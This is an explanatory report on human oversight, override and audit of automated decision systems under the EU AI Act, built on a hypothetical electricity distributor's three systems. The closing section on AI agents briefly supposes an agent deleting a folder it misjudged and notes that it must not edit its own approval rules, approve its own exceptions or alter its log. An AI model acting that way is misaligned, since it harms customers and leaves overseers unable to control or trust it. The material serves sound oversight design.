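Trading firms can cancel unfilled orders and can usually sell shares they bought by mistake, though at a loss. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A waterworks that adds too much chlorine can stop the pump, but that doesn't remove the chlorine already in the pipes or undo the exposure of people who drank the water.

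Exposure is also easier to measure in markets because it can be expressed in money. An electricity distributor could count customer-hours without power, but 20,000 customers without power for one hour and 1,000 without it for 20 hours give the same total. The second outage is much more dangerous for people who depend on medical devices. System B would therefore need a limit on the length of each outage as well as on the number of districts it cuts off.

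The greatest difference may be who bears the loss. The EU regulation requires firms to base their market and credit risk limits on factors such as their capital and risk tolerance. This works reasonably well because a firm that sets its limits too high can ruin itself, although Knight's trades also moved prices for other investors. When System B wrongly cuts off a district, most of the harm falls on customers, so the distributor's risk tolerance is a poor basis for its limits. The limits should instead depend on how long people in each district can safely go without power, and should require the energy regulator's approval.

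## Choosing and equipping the people who oversee

Preset limits and stop functions cannot deal with every fault, so operators also need people who notice when a system goes wrong and act in time. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

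The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They relaxed a broader duty in Article 4 on AI literacy among all staff who work with AI. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must still take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any individual's level. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones especially. The hypothetical distributor may therefore give its office staff a short course. If System B, which sheds load when a line approaches overload, is high-risk, the distributor must still ensure that the controllers who oversee it are competent.

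System A, which flags households for suspected meter tampering, is probably not high-risk. If the distributor nevertheless has staff check each flag before anyone loses power, Article 26(2) does not cover those staff. Its four requirements are still a good checklist for them, because courts have refused to treat a token check as a human decision.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of compliance, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight but not whether they can do it.

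Competence means being able to judge whether the system is right. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge the accuracy of an output, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. System B needs controllers who could run the network themselves. For System A, a meter technician would recognise a faulty meter, while an oversight expert might notice that the flags cluster among homes with solar panels. The distributor could put both on the team.

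Training should cover more than how to use the screen. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends teaching overseers how the system works, showing them examples of its failures and telling them which kind of error matters most. At the distributor, disconnecting an innocent household does more harm than letting a thief keep power for another week, so overseers should leave the power on when in doubt.

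Giving overseers the authority to override decisions takes more than writing it into their job description. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for throughput metrics not to harm the careers of overseers who override. For example, an overseer with a target of 60 cases a day has less time to meet it whenever they investigate a household.

Staff may also put the company's interests first without any such target. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to favour their employer's interests over fairness. Sterz and colleagues, on whose work the EDPS builds, therefore list "fitting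 intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight. Article 26(2) has no such condition, so a company could meet all four of its requirements with overseers who care only about revenue.

Support includes time, information and help. A controller on a night shift, for example, needs an on-call engineer who can explain an odd reading. Working conditions also matter. The EDPS describes content moderators at subcontractors who have seconds to judge violent material, often without counselling.

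The Act does not specify how many staff a deployer needs. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but only to carry out the oversight measures that the provider indicates. If System B's instructions require continuous monitoring, the distributor cannot also have the controller answer customers' calls.

### Whether overseers catch a machine's errors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that people keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

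People who oversee automated systems sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of an algorithm's errors.

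Controlled experiments also find automation bias among professionals. In a 2023 study in the journal Radiology, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose the right treatment less often when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS cites both studies to warn against assuming that expertise or explanations will protect people from a machine's mistakes.

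The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

These results may exaggerate the problem in a control room. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so the distributor should expect experience to reduce automation bias without removing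 it.

Experts also make mistakes when they work without a machine. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an everyday error rate of 3–5% among radiologists. A fair test of oversight therefore compares people using the machine with the same people working alone, and with the machine alone.

### When a person and a machine do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

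People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

One research team had used the same AI accuracy and experimental design for several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
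| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments predate today's models, which outperform people at more tasks, so there are probably now more tasks where people have trouble judging when to trust the machine.

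The distributor's overseers would probably judge the consumption graph less accurately than System A does, which is another reason to have them look for facts that the graph leaves out. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance like this. The average gain was positive but not statistically significant, so the idea is sensible but not yet well tested.

A study of court work supports giving overseers material they can check. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court may grant a default judgment, but someone should first verify that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people doing this with and without an AI assistant that supplied citations. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time per requirement fell by over 25%. People can test a machine's answer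 more easily when it cites a document than when it gives only a risk score.

People can also find errors in cases that an automated system doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food assistance payments. With weak AI detection, reviewing only the cases the AI flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors, while adding ordinary human review brought 25. Even when the AI found every error it could detect, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27. In practice, the advantage depends on how well people perform the ordinary review.

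### Ten people for 300 cases

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple condition for real review. If *V* is the number of cases in a period, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the staff time available, then

*V × L ≤ C*

System A flags 300 households a day. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the distributor needs 60 hours of checking a day. A person on a seven-and-a-half-hour shift may have six productive hours after breaks, handovers and training, so the distributor needs ten people. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 15 minutes per case, which divided the whole paid shift, including unproductive time, by the number of cases.

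The distributor needs those ten people on duty every day, which makes 3,650 shifts a year. If each employee works 215 shifts after weekends, leave and sickness, it has to employ about 17 people, and if it budgeted for only ten, it would be short-staffed almost every day.

The number of flags also varies. If System A flags 360 homes after a cold weekend, reviewing the extra 60 takes 12 more hours. The distributor should decide beforehand what happens to cases nobody has reviewed by the end of the day. Leaving those homes connected allows a little electricity theft, but disconnecting them automatically would defeat the purpose of the check.

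If ten people are too many, management can reduce any of the terms in the formula. It can raise System A's threshold so that the team reviews fewer households, though more thieves will escape. It can have a program attach the solar register and meter history to each case so that staff spend less time searching. Or it can tell staff to work faster, which is tempting because it needs no new equipment.

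### What a two-minute check misses

At two minutes per case, 300 cases take ten hours, and two people can do the work of ten. In two minutes they can look at the score and the graph, but they can hardly telephone anyone.

*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when a promotion reduces the hours a patent examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less, grants more patents and grants weaker ones. An overseer with too little time would probably also approve more of what System A proposes.

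Measurements of the effect's size vary widely. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI models, not people, as reviewers of drafts with planted errors. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes, so 12 minutes would allow four lookups and two minutes would be too short for one.

The following table assumes that the distributor's staff would perform like those AI reviewers and that performance changes linearly between the measured points. It also assumes that 15 of the 300 flags are wrong and that staff never clear a guilty household.

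| | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People on duty | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong flags caught | 57% | 21% |
| Innocent households kept connected, per day | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Innocent households disconnected, per day | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Share of all flags overridden | 2.8% | 1.1% |

On these assumptions, the shorter check would cut off about 1,900 more innocent households a year.

Data on people point to a smaller effect. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed 4,862 bowel scans and found that radiologists who took 16% longer over normal scans detected about 1% more polyps. If that relationship held when time was cut from 12 minutes to two, staff would catch only about 11% fewer errors, or 7.5 a day instead of 8.5. But the study compared radiologists who worked at different speeds, and none of them had to work six times faster. The radiologists also had everything they needed in the scan, while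 System A's overseers often need information from elsewhere.

The true loss could lie between these estimates or outside them. The distributor can find out by giving two groups the same 200 cases with known answers, allowing one group 12 minutes per case and the other group two minutes. The trial would take about 47 hours of staff time, less than one day's work for the full team.

### What an override rate can mean

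In the example, the distributor's override rate would fall from 2.8% to 1.1% if it shortened the check. A manager who saw only that drop might conclude that System A had improved. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an institution sees the errors its reviewers catch but gets no feedback on those they miss.

The same rate can therefore describe very different teams. These examples again use 300 flags a day:

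| Situation | Wrong flags | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 99% right, careful staff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1% |
| System 95% right, inattentive staff | 15 | 3 | 0 | 1% |
| System 95% right, careful staff | 15 | 15 | 0 | 5% |
| System 95% right, staff overturn 15 flags at random | 15 | About 1 | About 14 | 5% |

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to judge how much danger a person faces from domestic violence. External auditors found that officers agreed with its recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS observes that such agreement may reflect justified trust but raises doubts about how independently the officers judged. The rate alone can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how often the system was right.

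Some official guidance implies that a decision is effectively automated if people agree with the machine too often. This gives companies a reason to set a minimum override rate, which would be a mistake because staff can meet a quota by overturning flags at random, as in the last row of the table. Green adds that if a system needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

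A better approach is to check cases in which staff agreed with the machine. Before disconnecting these homes, the distributor could send an electrician to inspect a random sample of their meters and count how many households are innocent. An auditor can calculate the sample size needed. The distributor should also compare overseers whose cases are randomly assigned from the same pool. If most override 3% of decisions, someone who overrides 0.2% may not be checking, and someone who overrides 12% may be careless or may have noticed something the others missed.

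### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has some of the best experimental support. Green cites two studies in which making a preliminary decision improved people's joint performance with an algorithm. The EDPS recommends this for work that is not urgent. The method could suit System B when demand rises slowly over an afternoon, but not when a line will fail in 20 seconds.

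At System A, hiding the score doesn't hide the system's answer, because every household that reaches the team has been flagged. The distributor could mix in 60 households a day that System A did not flag, if it has a legal basis for examining their data. This would take 12 more hours of work a day, or two more people. Staff would still know that most cases were flagged, but they would have a reason to consider innocence each time, and the distributor could see how often they suspect households without good reason.

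Planted errors keep overseers alert when real errors are rare. Airport security systems insert fictional threat images among the X-rays of real bags at unpredictable intervals, then immediately show the screener whether they found or missed the threat. The EDPS describes this as a way to keep staff engaged but does not report how many more real threats they find as a result. There is more direct evidence for showing people failures during training, which research on process control found can reduce automation bias. The distributor can plant fictitious households among System A's cases if the software prevents them from triggering a real disconnection. Planting five a day would take an hour of work.

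The distributor could ask the overseer for a one-sentence explanation whether they confirm a flag or reject it, so that both answers take equal effort. This change is easy to make and follows from the experiment with 2,784 people.

A second overseer helps most when the two judge independently. If each caught 57% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 81%. In practice both may miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller, and using two people doubles the staff time. The EDPS distinguishes parallel review, in which neither person knows the other's verdict, from sequential review, in which one checks the other's decision. Parallel review prevents the first verdict from influencing the second, but someone then has to resolve disagreements, which may be common. Brady cites a study in which three experienced radiologists reinterpreted 60 scans, half of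 them their own earlier work. They had major disagreements with colleagues in 26% of cases and with themselves in 32%.

Rotation has weaker support as a remedy for inattention. The EDPS recommends term limits or rotation for supervisory roles such as auditors and review panels, to keep them impartial. That is a reason to move a senior overseer who has grown close to System A's supplier. Moving controllers between screens every hour or two might also keep them alert, since vigilance declines when faults are rare, but the EDPS recommendation is not evidence that it would. The distributor could test this by planting errors and checking whether controllers catch them.

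The main evidence for keeping manual skills comes from accidents. In 2009, ice briefly interrupted the airspeed data on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The EDPS attributes their response partly to inadequate training for flying without automation. The distributor's controllers have a similar task when they stop System B, and the earlier design gave them 15 minutes to take over. Each controller should practise this in timed simulator exercises several times a year, with one unfamiliar fault each time. If most need 25 minutes, the distributor must train them further or design the fallback to last longer.

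Training has limits, however. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

### Whether the overseer only takes the blame

Critics argue that oversight often protects the company more than the public. Madeleine Elish calls the overseer a "moral crumple zone", which protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Green argues that oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to front-line staff who have little control over it.

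His example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the technology companies blamed the police officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had decided to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

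*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that formal responsibility can mislead because, although a person may still make the final decision, the system influences what they notice and how confident they feel. An overseer who sees "93% likely tampering" in red at the top of the screen starts with a different impression of the case than one who sees twelve months of readings.

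One reply is that these are arguments against bad oversight. The EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage, rather than why the person missed one. Green doesn't propose removing people either. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he would require them to show evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve their case.

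Article 26(2) of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for equipping overseers, so an overseer's lack of training or time is evidence against the company. But the article does not protect overseers from discipline, so an employer could breach this duty and still dismiss the overseer. The Platform Work Directive does provide that protection for people who oversee platforms' automated systems.

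The charge is therefore justified wherever a company assigns responsibility without the means to exercise it. Two people checking 300 cases a day would be in that position. A manager who approves such a workload should sign a document stating the expected number of missed errors and accepting responsibility for them. The distributor should also promise in writing not to punish overseers for honest overrides or mistakes.

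Investigators also need protection against hindsight. Brady notes that people who know an outcome tend to believe they would have predicted it. After a wrongful disconnection, the distributor could mix the same file, with the outcome removed, into the ordinary cases of three other overseers. If two of them also approve the disconnection, the likely cause is the workload, the screen or the training, and disciplining the original overseer would not fix it.

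## Records and tests that satisfy an auditor

An operator that has given its overseers enough time, training and authority still has to prove it to auditors. Auditors usually arrive months after the decisions they examine, so they depend on records, interviews and tests. Some auditors enforce the law, while others check compliance with a standard that the operator chose or accepted in a contract.

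### Who audits, and against what

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority is normally the existing product regulator for AI in products such as lifts, and it is the financial supervisor for AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services. The article specifies no kind of body for critical infrastructure, so each member state decides who would inspect System B, the hypothetical distributor's load-shedding program.

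Providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and development data they need. The authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if audits and tests based on the documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. A provider with thorough test reports therefore has a better chance of keeping its code private. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities too.

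| Auditor | Criteria | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | AI Act | Law; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Data protection authority | GDPR | Law, already in force |
| Energy, financial or safety inspector | Rules of the sector | Mostly law or licence conditions |
| California's privacy agency | Rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits | Law for the businesses covered |
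| Certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
| Accounting firm | SOC 2 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| Internal audit | The company's own rules, often based on NIST's framework | Voluntary unless sector rules require it |

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the identity of the people who verified a match. System B's provider must therefore work out which events to log.

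It is unclear how much the log must contain about the overseer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors is not enough, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and machine, when oversight took place and who was responsible for the final decision.

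This probably goes too far as a reading of the law. Article 12 concerns the traceability of the system's functioning and mentions the people involved only for biometric identification. But pressing stop is an event in System B's operation, and a log that omits it would be of little use for identifying risks. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises recording both the action the system proposed or took and the action the person finally took. A provider should treat overseers' commands as a required part of the log, and details such as what was on their screens as good practice.

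Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If System B's provider stores the logs on its own servers, the distributor may control none of them, so the distributor's contract should guarantee it a copy, including after the contract ends.

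Six months is also short for an audit. If the distributor kept records only for that minimum period, an auditor who arrived in January to examine the previous year would find no records from before July.

The log should also show when staff recognised a problem. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Without the time of recognition, an auditor cannot check whether the deployer reported the incident immediately.

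The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, will add more detailed rules, with clauses on protecting logs, privacy and reassessing which events to record. It draws on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework

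The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains that clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, contain the auditable requirements, and Annex A contains the controls. Under the standard, a company must monitor its performance, carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct any problems they find. *ISO 42001 Evidence*, a guide from Teleport, which sells access-control software, lists operation, monitoring and event logs among the controls for which auditors want evidence.

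A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. According to iTeh Standards (2025), it covers initial certification, surveillance and recertification audits, how long an audit should take, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

The certificate applies to the management system, and auditors look at only a sample of what that system covers, so they may never have watched anyone stop System B. A customer who relies on the certificate should ask for its scope and for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others.

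The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, addresses disengagement more directly. Its outcome Manage 2.4, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, calls for mechanisms "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Here, "supersede" means bypass. The mechanisms must be "in place and applied", and staff must have assigned responsibilities and understand them. An auditor can test that understanding by asking a night-shift controller, without warning, who may stop System B and what will protect the lines afterwards.

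NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, also advises organisations to consider workable alternatives without AI. For System B, that would be the fixed-threshold program that takes over after a stop. NIST says the playbook's suggestions are voluntary and not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework, so an audit report should state which version the auditor used. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the framework has no internationally accepted certification, so a supplier that calls its AI "NIST certified" should have to explain the claim.

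### Approving changes that a program makes

Two older kinds of audit also affect override. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is an information security standard against which companies can be certified. Both are voluntary, but customers of cloud and telecoms companies often insist on one of them.

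Both expect a company to test and approve changes to its systems. They also expect segregation of duties, which normally means that no one person can write, approve and release the same change.

These controls assume a person is making the change. For System C, the agent that makes 2,000 server changes a day, staff can instead approve narrow categories in advance, such as installing signed security updates on test servers, and have the log link every change to the rule that permitted it. To keep duties separate, System C must not be able to edit those rules, approve its own exceptions or alter the log. It also needs its own account, because nobody can tell its changes from an administrator's if they share a login.

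System C makes 730,000 changes a year, and sampling works badly at that volume. If 1% of the changes were unauthorised, an auditor who picked 25 at random would have only a 22% chance of finding one. A simple program can instead compare every change with the approved rules, leaving the auditor to investigate the exceptions and check that the log is complete.

Change approval must not delay an emergency override. The distributor's procedure should let an engineer immediately stop System C or reverse a harmful change, and complete the paperwork afterwards. As with System B, only the restart needs approval first.

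### California's risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

California regulations require a business covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks before it begins certain activities, such as processing sensitive personal information or using automated technology for a significant decision. The business must review the assessment at least every three years. The state's list of significant decisions omits electricity disconnections, but a private distributor in California might still need an assessment because of the customer data it holds.

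Businesses whose data processing poses a significant security risk must also have a yearly cybersecurity audit. Those with revenue above $100 million must finish their first report by 1 April 2028, and smaller businesses by 2029 or 2030. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the work being audited.

The audit concerns security and does not measure whether overseers catch errors. But its rule that findings may not rely primarily on management's assertions would improve any override audit. Under that rule, the auditor has to examine documents, take samples, run tests or interview staff.

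### What an override record should contain

AESIA's non-binding guide to records (2025) suggests fields such as a unique identifier, the date and time of each action, the model version and settings, the source of the input data, the output and any alerts. These are enough to reconstruct what the machine did, but to judge the override, an auditor also needs to know the overseer's situation.

The record below covers the earlier example of a broken sensor that makes System B cut off one district every four minutes:

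| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification | Record 2041; software version and settings |
| What the system saw | Sensor 22 put Line 14 at 104% of its limit; a second meter put it at 71% |
| What the system did | Cut off District 3 at 14:00:00; District 5 was next |
| What the overseer saw | Copy of the screen at 14:01:00, with a warning of conflicting readings and three other open alarms |
| How long the overseer had | Three minutes from the warning until the next disconnection |
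| What the overseer did | Controller 17 pressed stop; the block took effect at 14:03:05 |
| Why | "Second meter disagreed with sensor 22", entered at 14:20 |
| What followed | Fallback started at 14:03:06; District 3 had power at 14:11; two people approved the restart two days later |

The controller entered the reason 17 minutes after pressing stop, and the record shows the delay so that an auditor can allow for hindsight. All the devices need synchronised clocks, since a two-minute error could make the controller seem to have acted before the warning.

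A copy of the screen matters because a log may contain warnings that nobody could reasonably have read. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, which a log entry reading "711 warnings displayed" would not have shown. The trader dismissed the pop-up. Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest. The UK's financial regulators fined the company £61.6 million in 2024. They found that it had no hard block to reject the whole order, and that the trader could override the pop-up without scrolling through it.

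The distributor should also record cases where an overseer agreed with the system or did not act in time, so that an auditor can check them for missed errors.

### How long to keep it

Long retention conflicts with the GDPR, which allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Detailed meter readings can reveal when a family is at home. But a household may sue two years after a wrongful disconnection, and the distributor would then need to show what its staff had checked.

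The AI Act's six-month minimum does not settle this conflict, because it gives way to data protection law. It probably doesn't apply to System A, the meter-tampering program, in any case. The distributor has to justify a period for each kind of data. One workable arrangement would be:

- Keep the decision, the times, the software version and the reason until the deadline for legal claims has passed, with a code in place of the customer's name.
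- Store the list that links codes to customers separately, and let few people open it.
- Delete detailed readings after the period for contesting and the yearly audit, except in disputed cases.
- Keep statistics that identify nobody for as long as they are useful.

Replacing names with codes reduces the risk but does not take the records outside the GDPR, since the distributor can still identify the household. AESIA also advises companies to have every deletion authorised and documented, and to keep records involved in legal proceedings until their deletion is authorised. Without such a hold, the routine deletion program might erase the readings a court has asked for.

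Override records also contain personal data about staff. If managers can search them for slow or unusual decisions, overseers may start agreeing with the machine to protect themselves. The distributor should limit that access and tell staff how it uses the records.

### Evidence that a control works

Auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A customer who wants to rely on a supplier's override should therefore ask for a Type 2 report and check that the tests included the override.

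The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 shows that safeguards can exist in a design, and appear in an inventory, but fail in operation. A gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. An independent switch should then have cut off the flow, but it could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. British regulators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and that the people who installed and operated the switch did not fully understand it.

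Public auditors have found similar gaps in the control of algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, and six failed its basic requirements. The weaknesses included poor control over performance, possible bias and unauthorised access. In 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported that about three-quarters of the tax office's AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, although the office had a procedure for them.

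For the distributor, the two kinds of evidence might look like this:

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stop function for System B | Manual and wiring diagram | Timed drill, with proof at the switches that commands stopped |
| Staff checks on System A | Written procedure and roster | Results with planted errors |
| Right to contest | Letter template and named reviewer | Time from a test customer's call to reconnection |
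| Logging | Retention policy | Reconstruction of an event chosen at random from five months ago |

### Fifty-nine planted errors

An auditor can also use planted errors to estimate how often overseers miss real ones. Suppose the distributor has given System A's overseers better records and now claims they miss fewer than 5% of wrong flags. It plants five fictitious innocent households a day among the real cases and reaches a total of 59 on the twelfth day.

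If overseers miss a share *p* of errors, the chance that they miss none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a miss rate of 5%, that chance is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%, for 59 trials and 5.1% for 58. A team that misses 5% or more would therefore complete 59 trials without a miss less than one time in 20, so a perfect result supports, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. This takes at least 59 trials.

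Two misses change the result more than most managers would expect. The team has missed 3.4% of the planted errors, which is still below 5%, but a much worse team could have had the same luck:

| Errors missed in 59 trials | Share missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | Trials needed to support "below 5%" with this many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 59 |
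| 1 | 1.7% | 7.8% | 93 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 10.3% | 124 |

With 15 wrong flags a day, about 270 households a year would be wrongly cut off at a miss rate of 5%, and about 560 at 10.3%. The test with two misses cannot rule out the higher rate.

The distributor has to set the number of trials beforehand. If it repeats the 59-trial test up to three times and reports only a pass, a team with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 14% chance of passing instead of 4.8%. A larger test is also less likely to fail a good team. Overseers who miss only 1% of errors would fail the 59-trial test 45% of the time, but would fail a test that allows two misses in 124 trials about 13% of the time.

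The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The planted errors resemble real ones in kind and difficulty. If all 59 involve solar panels, the result reveals nothing about faulty meters.
- Each error has the same chance of being missed, and one miss does not make another more likely.
- Overseers cannot recognise the planted cases and do not work more carefully because of the test.
- The cases cover the shifts, staff and workloads to which the claim applies.

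The test also needs cases of real theft, because an overseer who cleared every household would catch every planted error but make System A useless. For System B, the same test should be run in a simulator.

### Timed stop drills

A stop drill measures how long people and equipment take to end a harmful action, counted from the start of the fault. For System B, observers would record the times of the fault, the alarm, the decision to stop, the last command to reach a switch and the moment controllers were running the network by hand. They should confirm the stop at the switches, since a screen can display "stopped" while commands are still going out.

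Average times are misleading. In the example, a second district loses power four minutes after the first. If controllers stop System B in three minutes in nine drills and in six minutes in the tenth, the average of 3 minutes and 18 seconds looks safe, even though the second district would have lost power in the tenth drill.

If 20 drills all finish within four minutes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for planted errors. The distributor would need 59 drills without a failure to support a rate below 5%. It can run most of these in a simulator, spread across all the controllers, and test the real blocking device a few times a year when demand is low and the fallback is ready.

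The drills should include bad conditions, such as a night shift, several alarms at once, a program that no longer responds, or an on-call engineer who doesn't answer. Some should continue until controllers have taken over the network, to check that 15 minutes is enough. NIST's references include Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a tool that switches off servers at random to check that a service survives. That method could suit System C's test servers, but it would be reckless on a live electricity network.

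Auditors should ask to see the failed drills and what the distributor changed after each one. If no drill has failed in several years, the drills may be too easy, or staff may know when they are coming. An auditor can find out by choosing the fault and the hour of the next drill and telling only the shift manager.

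## Applying override requirements to AI agents in operations

The staffing plans and drills that suit Systems A and B are hard to apply to System C, the AI agent that makes 2,000 changes a day to the hypothetical distributor's servers. If overseers spent three minutes approving each change, they would need 100 hours a day. With six productive hours in a shift, the distributor would need 17 people on duty every day and about 29 on the payroll. Three minutes is also short for judging a change to a live server, and the earlier estimate for this agent allowed 15 minutes.

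### What agents change

Unlike System A, which makes one decision about a household from one set of readings, an agent takes a series of actions, each of which depends on the result of the last. If a technician asks System C to free some disk space, it might list the files, conclude that one folder holds only temporary data, delete the folder and restart a service. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a series of 200 steps has about an 18% chance of containing a mistake. An overseer who approves the steps one by one may miss it, because the command to delete the folder looks reasonable unless they noticed that the agent had misjudged its contents.

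Agents also work in parallel. If 20 copies of System C request approval at the same moment and the overseer takes three minutes to review each request, the last copy waits an hour. By then the other copies may have changed the servers, so the overseer may be approving an action based on outdated information.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, System C would make 16 irreversible changes a day. The distributor should count System C's irreversible changes itself, because Claude classified the actions in the study and nearly half of them came from software engineering.

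### How much work an agent can do alone

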